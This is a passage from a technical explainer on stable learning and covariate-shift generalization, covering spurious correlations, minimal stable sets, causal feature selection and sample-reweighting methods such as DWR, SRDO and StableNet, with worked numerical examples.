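The true coefficient of V is zero, so both terms are errors. The first arises because V is correlated with what the model leaves out, and the second carries over any error in the coefficient of S through the correlation between S and V. In the example, the first term is 0.4 and the second is zero. Kuang and colleagues propose reweighting the training samples to remove these correlations. S and V are already uncorrelated in the example, so reweighting would help only if it also made V uncorrelated with the missing curve.

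#### Adding a minority from the other environment

With latent heterogeneity, the training data contain both kinds of sample. Suppose 90% have V = q + n, 10% have V = −q + n, and no label distinguishes them. The covariance of V with Y is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the coefficient of V falls to 0.8/2.5 = 0.32. The table gives each model's mean squared error, excluding the noise in Y.

| Linear model | Where V = q + n | Where V = −q + n | Pooled 90/10 data |
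|---|---|---|---|
| S and V, trained on the first kind only | 0.100 | 1.700 | 0.260 |
| S and V, trained on the 90/10 mixture | 0.116 | 1.396 | 0.244 |
| S alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The minority reduces the reliance on V but doesn't eliminate it. In general, the coefficient on V is 0.4 times the difference between the two shares, so ERM drops V only if the shares are equal. With one test environment of each kind, the model trained on the mixture has an average error of 0.756 and a stability error of 0.905. A model that uses only S has an average error of 0.5 and a stability error of zero.

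Whether using V is a mistake depends on the test data. If a share r of the test samples is of the second kind, the model trained on the mixture has an error of 0.116 + 1.28r, which is below 0.5 when r is below 30%. An analyst who expects r to stay near 10% should use V, but one who has no idea what r will be has good reason not to.

### Why a pooled validation set hides the failure

Analysts usually choose between models by their error on held-out data. If the analyst holds out a random fifth of her training data, about 90% of it will also be of the first kind. The model with V will have an error of about 0.244 beyond the noise, and the model without it 0.50, so she will choose the model with V. Cross-validation doesn't help because it repeats the same comparison on other random subsets, and a larger validation set only gives a more precise estimate of the error on the training mix.

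With domain labels, she could compute the error separately for each kind of sample and see that it is 1.396 for the minority. In the pooled score, the minority's error has a weight of only one tenth.

Averages can hide failures in test data as well. Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution are also more accurate on shifted data, and some have inferred that harmful correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can depend on averaging. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays in four datasets and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the test set), where models that did better on the training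 distribution tended to do worse.

This subset came from a search for a negative correlation, which is a reason for caution. However, the search and the final test used separate models, and random subsets kept the positive correlation. The search was less successful on PACS, a collection of images in different artistic styles, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was 6% of the test set. The results are good evidence that an average can hide a large failure, but weaker evidence about covariate shift, because the relation between image and diagnosis may also differ between hospitals.

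Validation scores can be misleading even with group labels if the minority group is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that the validation scores of corrected models significantly overestimated their test performance. On one version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, setting 1 of a correction method scored best on the validation data, but setting 6 scored best on the test data. With only two minority samples in the validation data, an extensive search may find a model that classifies both correctly by chance.

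The analyst can still use her own data, without domain labels, to check whether her model is misspecified. Wen and colleagues describe a test that Halbert White proposed in 1981. If a regression model is well specified, reweighting the training samples should not change the solution in large samples, so a change means the model is misspecified. In the example, regressing Y on S alone gives a slope of 1 in the full data, but about 2.1 among samples with positive S and −0.1 among those with negative S. These differences show that a straight line is the wrong shape, but not that V is unreliable. The test also cannot detect errors in regions with no training samples.

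### Whether flexible models escape

Adding S² to the model in the example makes it well specified, and the coefficient of V then goes to zero as the data grow. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 training samples from the first environment, the standard large-sample formula gives an expected error beyond the noise of about 0.004 in the first environment and 0.020 in the second. The shift still multiplies the error by five, but 0.020 is tiny compared with 1.70.

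Neural networks can represent such curves without anyone specifying them. Ge and colleagues therefore argue that large modern models are "approximately" well specified, which would make their theorem relevant to practice. This is a serious objection to the case for special methods. But the theorem applies when the number of parameters is fixed and there is enough data to estimate them, and Amortila and colleagues show that ERM can fail even when the model is approximately right everywhere.

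#### Too little data for so flexible a model

A model that can represent more functions needs more data to rule out the wrong ones. If the analyst assumes only that the true function has smoothness β in d covariates, the best achievable squared error without shift shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of training examples. With smoothness 1 and ten covariates, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the error under shift, which also depend on how well the training distribution covers the test distribution. Ge and colleagues note an earlier result that ERM is provably suboptimal under covariate shift for some of these flexible function classes, even though the classes contain the true function.

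Analysts with limited data often restrict the model, which can reintroduce misspecification. Kuang and colleagues give the example of the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. When there are many relevant covariates and few samples, the lasso omits some of the relevant ones, and the coefficients of the others then depend on their correlations with those omitted. If those correlations change, the predictions become unstable, as they do when a linear model omits a nonlinear term.

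#### Regions with almost no training data

The support condition guarantees only that a test input could occur in training, so the input may still be extremely rare. In the first environment of the example, a sample with S = 2 has q = 3, so V is close to 3. In the second environment, V is close to −3 for the same S, which is more than eight standard deviations from the training value. Normally distributed noise makes such a point possible in the first environment, but no real dataset would contain one. The quadratic model predicts well there because its formula remains correct beyond the data. A neural network's prediction there depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

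Latent heterogeneity helps with this problem. In the 90/10 mixture, about a tenth of the samples with S near 2 have V near −3, and their average outcome is the same as the majority's. A flexible model with enough data could learn from them that V doesn't matter. In practice, it may instead learn a rule that works for the majority and treat the minority as exceptions.

#### A preference for features that are easy to learn

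Many researchers attribute this behaviour to training's tendency to rely on simple features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse it mathematically in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setting, each input consists of a core feature, which determines the outcome apart from noise, and a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the core one. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature with an independent one and compute how far the model's output still varies with the original label. In a picture of a boat, for example, this would mean replacing the boat with a truck and keeping the blue background.

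Ordinary linear regression with more samples than covariates shows no such reliance on average, because the linear model is well specified. Ridge regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, does show it. Suppose S and V have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, Y = S + noise, and the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients. Even with infinite data, the coefficients are then 0.725 for S and 0.225 for V instead of 1 and 0, because spreading the weight over two correlated covariates reduces the penalty. The squared error, excluding the noise, is 0.015 in training and 0.238 if the correlation changes to −0.9.

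Tuning the penalty does not necessarily avoid this. Bombari and Mondelli prove, under conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest test loss on the training distribution lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increases with the penalty. With limited data, some penalty reduces the noise in the estimates, and the spurious feature helps prediction as long as the correlation lasts. Tuning on a pooled validation set would therefore select a model that relies on the spurious feature.

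Setting the penalty to zero doesn't solve the problem for very large models. Bombari and Mondelli study random-features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. When such a model has many more parameters than samples, its predictions come close to those of linear regression with a positive ridge penalty, even if the training objective contains none. The strength of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. In simulations with 2,000 samples, the penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, and the model relied on the spurious feature. For an almost linear activation, it was about 0.005, and the reliance nearly vanished.

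Bombari and Mondelli also trained ordinary two-layer networks on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks. These networks relied on colour and background even with little or no penalty. The digits are a fairer test of covariate shift than Colored MNIST, because the label is the digit itself. To test the role of simplicity, they made the backgrounds of the boats and trucks harder to learn by evening out their dominant patterns. They tested linear regression and random features models, and both then relied on the backgrounds less.

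Waterbirds, a larger image task, provides similar evidence. Its images show birds placed on photographs of water or land, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The bird determines the label whatever the background, so a change in the pairings is close to a pure covariate shift. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) reports that an ERM-trained model was only 57.3% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background.

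By the end of training, the loss no longer distinguished typical samples from exceptions, so the network had enough capacity to fit both. Kumar argues that it classifies the typical samples by a shared rule and fits each exception individually. In support of this, a fixed perturbation of the inputs changed the predictions for exceptions far more often than for typical samples. Using this difference to find the exceptions and rebalance the training data raised the worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available. The training data therefore contained enough information to train a much better model than ERM produced.

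How a network is trained also matters. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger learning rates make networks more robust to spurious correlations. The same architecture and data can therefore produce models that differ in how much they rely on V, and a pooled validation score does little to distinguish them.

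## Which variables a stable predictor should use

Restricting a model to the stable variables protects it when their relation to the other covariates changes. To do this, an analyst without test data needs a definition of S that refers only to the training data. Xu and colleagues call a subset S of the covariates a stable variable set if

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

in the training distribution. In other words, someone who knows only S can predict the average outcome as well as someone who knows every covariate. A stable set is minimal if no smaller subset of it also satisfies the equation. In the hospital example, {treatment} and {treatment, income} are both stable sets, {income} is not, and {treatment} is the minimal one.

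### Why a condition on the training data is enough

Suppose that the test distribution is any covariate shift with the same support, and that the learning algorithm can fit any conditional expectation. Xu and colleagues prove that a set of covariates then allows the best possible prediction on the test data if and only if it is a stable set in the training data. For squared loss, the argument has four steps:

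1. Under covariate shift, E[Y | X] is the same function m(X) in training and test.
2. The test error of a predictor g(S) exceeds the lowest possible error by E_te[(g(S) − m(X))²].
3. If S is a stable set, m(X) depends only on S, so choosing g = m makes this excess zero.
4. Conversely, if some g(S) makes the excess zero, it equals m(X) wherever test inputs can fall. Training inputs have the same support, so g(S) = m(X) there too, and S is a stable set.

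The condition involves only the mean outcome because that is the best prediction under squared loss and binary cross-entropy. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which can depend on a covariate that has no effect on the mean. Outcomes with three or more unordered classes have no mean, so the definition may not apply to them.

A second theorem states that there is exactly one minimal stable set, and that the stable sets are exactly those that contain it. The main step is to show that the overlap of any two stable sets A and B is also stable. If two points have the same values in the overlap, changing some covariates outside A and then some outside B turns the first point into the second. Neither change affects m, so m depends only on the overlap.

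The input halfway along this route must be possible, which the strictly positive density assumption guarantees by allowing every combination of covariate values. A survey taken on a single day violates the assumption if it records both age and date of birth, because date of birth determines age. If the outcome depends on age, each of these covariates is a minimal stable set by itself, and the two sets have no overlap. Columns of zeros and ones that mark a patient's region also violate the assumption, since no patient lives in two regions. Covariates that are nearly copies of each other satisfy it, but a finite dataset may not be enough to tell which of them matters.

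### Why drop anything if the full set is also stable

The full set X is always a stable set. By the first theorem, it is exactly as good as the minimal stable set, so an analyst with a perfect learning algorithm gains nothing by dropping income. Dropping covariates can therefore help only because real learning is imperfect.

One of these is misspecification. If a model uses only S, its excess error is E_te[(g(S) − m(S))²], which depends only on the distribution of S, so changes in how V relates to S cannot affect it. A misspecified model that also uses V lacks this protection. The protection is partial, because a poor g(S) can still fail when the distribution of S shifts, as with the straight line fitted to a cubic curve.

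The other is limited data. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, consider a correctly specified linear regression with normally distributed covariates and no shift. With p covariates, n samples and noise variance σ², the expected excess error is

σ²p / (n − p − 1).

With 1,000 samples and a noise variance of 1, using 200 covariates costs 0.25, while using only the 20 that matter costs 0.02.

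Covariate shift can make the error added by keeping V much larger. Suppose S and V have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in training. Without a shift, keeping V roughly doubles the sampling error, from σ²/n to 2σ²/n. If the correlation becomes −0.9, the trace formula of Ge and colleagues gives about 19σ²/n. The model is correct and the true coefficient of V is zero, but that coefficient is hard to estimate precisely from the training data, and the shift magnifies the resulting prediction error.

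Wan and colleagues measured how much extra covariates increase prediction error on 3,450 synthetic tasks with 1,000 samples each, 40 to 1,000 covariates and no shift. They trained six kinds of model, once on all covariates and once on only the true Markov boundary, the smallest set that makes all other covariates irrelevant to Y. The median reduction in error from using only the boundary was 35% for ridge regression and 24% for a neural network. It was 18% for TabICL and 12% for TabPFN, two large models pretrained on synthetic tables. For XGBoost and the lasso, which already do some variable selection, it was 4% and 2%.

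In practice, the analyst has to estimate the boundary. When Wan and colleagues did so with three standard algorithms, the estimated sets rarely beat the full set of covariates. With TabPFN and 200 covariates, even the best algorithm's set beat the full set on only 37% of tasks. One reason is that including an unnecessary covariate adds an error of about σ²/n, which shrinks as data accumulate, while omitting a necessary one adds an error that no amount of data removes. An analyst in doubt should therefore usually keep a covariate when there is no shift, but under shift an unnecessary covariate can add much more error.

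Xu and colleagues tested the minimal set under shift, using simulated data with five stable and five unstable covariates. They selected samples so that two of the unstable covariates correlated strongly with f(S), the predictable part of the outcome. They then ranked the covariates with a reweighting method, trained a small neural network on the top few, and tested it in ten environments, with the correlation reversed in half of them. The network did best with exactly the five stable covariates. This supports the theory, but they built the data to have a clean division between S and V.

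### The Markov boundary and the stable blanket

The Markov boundary is a stricter notion than the minimal stable set, because it has to preserve the whole distribution of Y and not just the mean. Xu and colleagues prove that it always contains the minimal stable set, and they use an earlier example to show that the two can differ. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

Y = f(X₁) + noise with standard deviation |g(X₂)|.

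X₂ affects the spread of the outcomes but not their average, so the minimal stable set is {X₁}, while the Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂}. An analyst who predicts a single number under squared loss can ignore X₂, but one who also reports a range needs it.

For a binary outcome, the minimal stable set and the Markov boundary are the same, because the mean is the probability that Y = 1, which determines the whole distribution. The minimal stable set's smaller size is therefore an advantage only in regression. Xu and colleagues argue that this set is also easier to find, because finding the Markov boundary usually requires conditional independence tests, which are notoriously difficult.

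Neither set is designed for changes in P(Y | X). Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) propose the stable blanket to handle such changes in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. They describe differences between environments as interventions on some of the variables, but never on Y. The blanket excludes every direct effect of Y that an intervention changes, and everything downstream of it. It consists of Y's direct causes, Y's remaining direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

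A variant of their example shows the difference. Let Y be the severity of a disease, X₁ a cause of it, and X₂ and X₃ two laboratory measurements:

Y = X₁ + noise,
X₂ = Y + c + noise,
X₃ = Y + noise.

X₁ and the three noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The constant c, the calibration error of the instrument that measures X₂, is 0 at the training hospital and 3 at the next one. The table shows the mean squared error of the best training predictor for each set.

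| Covariates used | What the set is | Error at c = 0 | Error at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Direct causes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁, X₃ | Stable blanket | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | Markov boundary and minimal stable set | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The best prediction from all three covariates is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ − c)/3, which changes with c. A change in c is therefore not a covariate shift, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems of Xu and colleagues. But it does show that "stable" has two meanings in this literature. A minimal stable set is sufficient for prediction in the training data, and is reliable elsewhere only if P(Y | X) stays the same. A stable blanket remains reliable under specified interventions that change P(Y | X).

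The stable blanket equals the Markov boundary when there are no interventions, and contains only the direct causes of Y when there are interventions on every other variable. Analysts cannot estimate it from an unlabelled mixture of training data, because they need to know which environment each sample came from.

### When stable variables are causes

In the standard model of Xu and colleagues, Y = f(S) + noise, the minimal stable set is the set of direct causes of Y. This holds because the noise is independent of all the covariates. That condition rules out measured effects of Y, such as X₃ above, because an effect of Y depends on the noise in Y. It also rules out unmeasured causes of Y that are correlated with the covariates.

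Without that condition, stable variables need not be causes. A barometer reading does not cause storms, but it belongs in the minimal stable set if the dataset does not record air pressure. Kuang and colleagues call their stable features "causal" but concede that "structural" might be a better word in some applications. Their example is a cat's ears, nose and whiskers, which identify it as a cat in any photograph but do not cause it to be one.

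Kuang and colleagues assume no unmeasured confounders. If the hospitals do not record how ill patients are on arrival, and poor patients arrive sicker at the first hospital, then income predicts survival there even among patients with the same treatment. Income therefore belongs to the minimal stable set in that hospital's data. If poor patients at the second hospital do not arrive sicker, P(Y | X) is different there and the guarantee no longer holds. An unmeasured confounder does less harm to prediction if its relation to the recorded covariates never changes, but it would still bias an estimate of the treatment's effect.

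The best-known test of causal variables on real data is Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, which covers 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used existing research to choose the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. Models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to these causes in every task, both in the training domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no further in the new domains than that of the causal models.

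This is strong evidence against selecting variables by causal status alone, but weaker evidence against using the minimal stable set. Nastl and Hardt's strict selection kept only 5 of 7,491 features for predicting hospital mortality, which probably left out many that a stable set should include. For diabetes, it excluded hypertension, which diabetes can cause. Hypertension would belong to the minimal stable set if it helps predict diabetes once the other features are known. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.

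Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets where causal features did worst. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among the features whose relation to the outcome changed most. Machlanski and colleagues infer that these features were misclassified or confounded. For many non-causal features, the relation to the outcome hardly changed, so discarding them only lost information.

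Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory either, but doubt its assumptions hold in data of this kind. They argue that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. This demand seems fair, and it applies to stable learning too.

### The argument for stable learning

The case for predicting from S alone has five premises:

1. P(Y | X) is the same in training and in use.
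2. The relation between S and V may change a lot, in ways the analyst cannot foresee.
3. Her model is too simple, or her data too few, for ordinary training to ignore V.
4. Some covariates are unnecessary, and she can tell which ones from the pooled data.
5. She is willing to lose some accuracy where V helps in order to avoid large errors where it misleads.

None of these assumptions is far-fetched, but they are hard to satisfy together. For example, adding covariates can make a constant P(Y | X) more plausible, but it also makes the unnecessary ones harder to identify.

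If P(Y | X) changes, S may be as unreliable as V, and this can't be detected from pooled training data. If the relation between S and V hardly changes, dropping V discards useful information. In support of this second point, causal features performed better in simulations by Nastl and Hardt only after a strong shift.

If the model is flexible enough and the data are plentiful, ordinary training learns to ignore V. If every covariate is necessary, the minimal stable set is X, so there is nothing to drop. If the analyst misidentifies S, she may drop a variable she needs, which can be worse than keeping V. If she cares only about average accuracy on a population like the training data, she should use whichever variables predict best there.

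### Other ways to solve the problem

The obvious alternative to discarding variables is to use a richer model, so that the premise about simple models no longer applies. This also avoids the risk of discarding something useful. However, TabPFN and TabICL improved when given only the variables in the true boundary, which suggests that even strong pretrained models do not fully ignore redundant columns when they have 1,000 samples.

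More varied training data can help without any special method. In Pfister and colleagues' example with only X₁ and X₂, pooled least squares gives X₂ the coefficient 1/(2 + v), where v is the variance of c across the training environments, so the coefficient is 0.5 when c never varies and 0.1 when v is 8. They prove more generally that, in linear models, the coefficients of variables outside the stable blanket go to zero as the interventions grow stronger. An analyst who can buy data from hospitals that differ widely may do better to spend her money on that than on a new algorithm, but the variation has to affect the variables that will later shift.

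Domain labels can reveal changes in P(Y | X) that are hard to see in pooled data. When labels are easy to get, there is little reason not to use them, although they help less if the recorded environments are all alike or are themselves mixtures.

The analyst could also wait for a few labelled samples from the target domain, where she will use the model. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) analyse this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* They train one predictor on each candidate set of variables, using plentiful source data, and use the target samples to choose among the predictors. If the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by a margin Δ, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates unless the number of target samples is at least of order log(number of candidates)/Δ.

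When the margin is large enough and one candidate is nearly optimal, an analyst with d covariates can get within ε of the lowest error using on the order of d target samples instead of d/ε. For 20 covariates and an ε of 0.01, that is 20 samples instead of 2,000, ignoring constants. Kostin and colleagues also explain why invariant predictors often do worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks. The source data may not reveal which set is invariant, and even the invariant set may predict poorly on a particular target.

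All of these remedies except the richer model require information that the analyst doesn't have in covariate-shift generalization. Stable learning is mainly for cases where she cannot get that information.

### From covariate balancing to stable learning

The idea of finding S by reweighting comes from causal inference. To estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records, researchers have to account for other differences between treated and untreated patients. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) proposed weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment that the patient received, given the covariates. Later methods, such as Hainmueller's entropy balancing (2012), directly choose weights that make the two groups' covariates match.

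These methods assume that the researcher knows which variable is the treatment. Kuang and colleagues extend them to prediction by treating each covariate in turn as the treatment, with a single set of weights for all of them. In the first hospital, 90% of rich patients and 10% of poor patients get the better treatment. If there are equal numbers of rich and poor patients, treated poor patients and untreated rich patients get a weight of 5, and everyone else gets a weight of 5/9.

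After reweighting, half of each income group is treated and 60% of each group survives, so the apparent effect of income disappears. The survival rates are still 80% for treated patients and 40% for untreated patients. The analyst did not have to know in advance that income was the unstable variable.

Cui and Athey (2022) set out the broader programme in *Stable learning establishes some common ground between causal inference and machine learning*. Researchers usually present causal inference as a way to extend machine learning from prediction to decisions about interventions. Cui and Athey argue that it can also improve prediction where stability, explainability or fairness matters.

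Variable selection works most naturally when each covariate has its own meaning, as income and treatment do. A single pixel has no fixed meaning, because a cat's ear can appear anywhere in a photograph. A neural network must first turn the pixels into features, and if a feature mixes the cat with the grass behind it, selecting features cannot separate the two.

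## Reweighting training samples to make covariates independent

Stable learning reweights training samples to separate stable from unstable variables. The analyst chooses positive sample weights w(x), averaging one, that make the covariates statistically independent in the weighted data, then fits a simple model, usually linear, to those data. Xu and colleagues call this independence-driven importance weighting and prove that, with perfect weights and unlimited data, every unstable variable gets a coefficient of zero.

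These weights create an artificial population in which the covariates are independent, so V cannot act as a proxy for S or for a nonlinear effect of S that the model omits. The density ratio in ordinary importance weighting instead makes the training sample resemble the population on which the analyst expects to use the model.

### Why unstable variables get a coefficient of zero

Write E_w for an average in the weighted data, so that E_w[h] = E_tr[w(X)h]. Suppose the weights make all the covariates mutually independent with mean zero, and that the averages below are finite. The proof has three steps:

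1. Weighting leaves the relation between inputs and outcome unchanged, because w(x) cancels: P_w(y | x) = w(x)P(x, y) / [w(x)P(x)] = P(y | x). The expected outcome given all the covariates is therefore still E(Y | S).
2. Weighted least squares gives the coefficients Σ_w⁻¹E_w[XY], where Σ_w = E_w[XXᵀ]. For two different covariates, E_w[X_i X_j] = E_w[X_i]E_w[X_j] = 0, so Σ_w is diagonal. Each covariate's coefficient is then E_w[X_i Y] / E_w[X_i²], as if it were the only one in the regression.
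3. For an unstable variable V, E_w[VY] = E_w[V·E(Y | S)] = E_w[V]·E_w[E(Y | S)] = 0.

No step assumes that E(Y | S) is linear, so V gets a coefficient of zero even if the linear model is misspecified. The method also uses no domain labels or test inputs, because the weights depend only on the training covariates.

The result extends to logistic regression. At the minimum of the weighted logistic loss, the weighted average of V times the prediction error is zero. If the model doesn't use V, its expected prediction error depends only on S, so this average equals E_w[V] times the weighted average prediction error, which is zero. The logistic loss is convex, so a model that satisfies this condition for every covariate minimizes it.

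The weights of 5 and 5/9 in the hospital example come from this requirement. If income and treatment were independent, each combination of the two would contain 25% of patients. Treated poor patients make up 5% of the data and treated rich patients 45%, so their weights are 25/5 and 25/45. If the training data mix several hospitals, the rare combinations may come mostly from one of them, and the weights increase those patients' influence even though no one knows which hospital they came from.

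### Stable variables can get a coefficient of zero too

The converse result is weaker. Xu and colleagues prove that, for each variable in the minimal stable set, some weights make the covariates independent and give that variable a nonzero coefficient. They do not prove that the weights an algorithm finds will do this. They note an exception in "very rare cases," where a variable affects the outcome but has no linear correlation with it in the weighted data.

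A symmetric U-shaped effect is one such case. If Y = S² + noise and the weighted distribution of S is symmetric around zero, then E_w[S·S²] = 0, so S gets a coefficient of zero even though it is the only covariate that affects Y. Weights that favour positive values of S would reveal the effect, but nothing makes an algorithm choose them.

Interactions can cause the same problem. If Y = S₁S₂ + noise, the coefficient of S₁ is E_w[S₂], which is zero whenever S₂ has mean zero. This example strictly contradicts the theorem, because Xu and colleagues also require every covariate to have mean zero in the weighted data. Their proof doesn't impose that requirement, and the theorem holds if the regression has an intercept instead. But most analysts standardize their covariates, so a pure interaction can easily go unnoticed. A coefficient near zero is therefore better evidence of no linear effect than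 of no effect at all.

### Global balancing

In 2018, Kuang and colleagues proposed global balancing for binary covariates and a binary outcome. The method treats each covariate j in turn as the treatment and compares the weighted means of all the other covariates between samples with X_j = 1 and samples with X_j = 0. The imbalance for j is the sum of the squared differences, and the method looks for one set of weights that makes the total imbalance over all j small. In the hospital data, 90% of the rich and 10% of the poor get the better treatment. The weights above reduce this difference of 0.8 to zero.

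Kuang and colleagues show that weighting each sample by 1/P(x) balances the covariates perfectly as the number of samples goes to infinity. These weights give every combination of covariate values the same total weight, so samples with X_k = 1 carry half of the weight whether X_j is 1 or 0. The proof assumes overlap, meaning that X_j can be either 0 or 1 whatever values the other covariates take.

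With p binary covariates there are 2^p combinations, or about a million for p = 20. The simulated datasets in the same paper have at most 4,000 samples and at least 20 covariates, so they cannot contain every combination. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a strong assumption but expect approximate balance to help anyway.

Balancing the means makes each pair of binary covariates independent, but the zero-coefficient proof requires V to be independent of all the stable variables jointly. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent coin flips coded as 1 and −1, Y = S₁S₂, and V equals S₁S₂ in 90% of samples and −S₁S₂ in the rest. Every pair of covariates is already independent, so equal weights give an imbalance of zero. Yet the regression gives V a coefficient of 0.8 and both stable variables coefficients of zero. Also balancing the product S₁S₂ would fix this, an option Kuang and colleagues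 mention. However, 20 covariates have 190 such products, and most analysts would not know which ones matter.

The full method, Deep Global Balancing Regression, also compresses the covariates with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns a short code from which it can reconstruct its input. It has three parts, which it updates in turn until the total loss stops falling:

1. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the covariates from the code.
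2. The weights balance the code of the other covariates between samples with X_j = 1 and samples with X_j = 0, for every j.
3. A weighted logistic regression predicts the outcome from the code.

A shorter code is easier to balance and can capture interactions. But one element of the code may mix S with V, and the proof above doesn't apply to a regression on mixed features.

Ordinary validation data would favour settings that rely on V, so Kuang and colleagues construct artificial validation sets. They treat covariates with small estimated effects as unstable and resample the training data to change how those covariates are distributed. They then choose the settings that minimize average error plus five times stability error. This requires no domain labels, but it works only if the first estimates already separate S from V reasonably well.

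### Decorrelated Weighted Regression

Two years later, Kuang and colleagues extended the approach to continuous covariates with Decorrelated Weighted Regression (DWR). Two variables are independent if every power of one is uncorrelated with every power of the other, under conditions that bounded variables satisfy. No algorithm can check infinitely many powers, so DWR uses only the first, which means that it removes linear correlations. It minimizes

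Σ_i W_i (Y_i − X_iβ)²

over the weights W and the coefficients β, subject to limits on four quantities:

- the sum of the squared weighted covariances between covariates;
- the average squared weight, which keeps the weights from becoming too uneven;
- the distance of the average weight from one;
- the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the lasso.

The algorithm starts with every weight at one and every coefficient at zero. It improves the weights by gradient descent with the coefficients fixed, then the coefficients with the weights fixed, and repeats until the loss converges. Each round takes time proportional to np² for n samples and p covariates.

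The penalty on squared weights also helps to choose among solutions. With ten covariates and 2,000 samples, there are 2,000 weights but only 45 pairwise covariances, so many sets of weights remove all the correlations. The penalty favours the most even set.

DWR fits the weights and the coefficients together, and lowering the weight of a badly predicted sample reduces the loss, so the weights depend partly on the outcome Y. The first step of the proof no longer holds if the weights depend on Y. Xu and colleagues analyze a two-step version that learns the weights from the covariates alone and then runs the regression.

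#### Where removing linear correlations is not enough

In the earlier example, S is standard normal, q = S² − 1, Y = S + 0.5q + noise and V = q + n. The covariance of S and V is E[S³ − S] = 0, so they are already uncorrelated and the two-step version of DWR leaves every weight at one. Weighted least squares then reduces to ordinary least squares and again gives V a coefficient of 0.4. The squared error beyond the noise is still 0.10 in the training environment and 1.70 where V = −q + n.

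Under full independence, the weighted average of Vq becomes E_w[V]E_w[q]. If the weights preserve the marginal distributions of S and V, this product is zero, so V gets a coefficient of zero and S keeps its coefficient of 1. The error is then 0.50 in both environments, the same as for a model that uses S alone.

DWR could also succeed here if it made V uncorrelated with S² as well as S. Kuang and colleagues suggest adding such higher powers. But an analyst who suspects that S² matters can add it directly to the regression, which makes the model well specified and removes the need for weights.

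### Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator

Shen and colleagues aim for full independence with the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO). The method creates an artificial dataset with independent covariates and then treats it like the test inputs in ordinary importance weighting:

1. Build each artificial sample by drawing every covariate separately from its own column of the training data. For example, one artificial patient may combine the income of one real patient with the treatment of another.
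2. Label the artificial samples 1 and the real samples 0, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Give each real sample the weight P(1 | x) / P(0 | x), the classifier's odds that it is artificial.
4. Divide the weights by their average, so that they average one.

With equal numbers of real and artificial samples, the odds estimate

w(x) = P(x₁)P(x₂)⋯P(x_p) / P(x₁, …, x_p).

The numerator is the distribution the covariates would have if they were independent. In the hospital data, treated poor patients are 25% of the artificial samples and 5% of the real ones, so a perfect classifier gives odds of 5 to 1 that such a patient is artificial. These weights preserve each covariate's own distribution, unlike the 1/P(x) weights of global balancing, which would give the 1% of patients with a rare condition as much total weight as the other 99%.

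The classifier has to be nonlinear because each covariate has the same distribution in the real and the artificial data, and only the combinations differ. Logistic regression on the raw covariates could not separate the two and would give every sample the same weight. Xu and colleagues use a small neural network with hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and cut off very large and very small weights.

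Combining columns at random can produce samples that could never occur. If separate columns of zeros and ones mark a patient's region, some artificial patients will live in two regions. No weighting of real patients can reproduce these patients, so the covariates cannot become independent. In the example with S and V, every combination is possible, but many of the combinations that need a large weight are so rare that a realistic dataset would contain none, which is one reason the method needs a lot of data.

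Independence also addresses the collinearity problem that Shen and colleagues analysed, in which correlated covariates can turn a small misspecification error δ into a slope error of as much as δ/γ. If the weights leave p standardized covariates with correlations no larger than ξ, then γ² is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. With ten covariates and correlations of at most 0.02, the bound on the slope error is about 1.1δ, compared with 3.2δ for two covariates with a correlation of 0.9.

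### StableNet

DWR and SRDO need a table of covariates, which images lack. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to features learned by a neural network. Its method, StableNet, alternates between training the network on a weighted loss and choosing sample weights that make the network's features less dependent on one another.

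To detect nonlinear dependence, StableNet transforms each feature with several random functions of the form

√2 cos(ωx + φ),

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. These are called random Fourier features. For every pair of features, the method computes the covariances between the transformed versions and chooses weights that minimize the sum of their squares. Zhang and colleagues consider five functions per feature enough to judge whether two features are independent.

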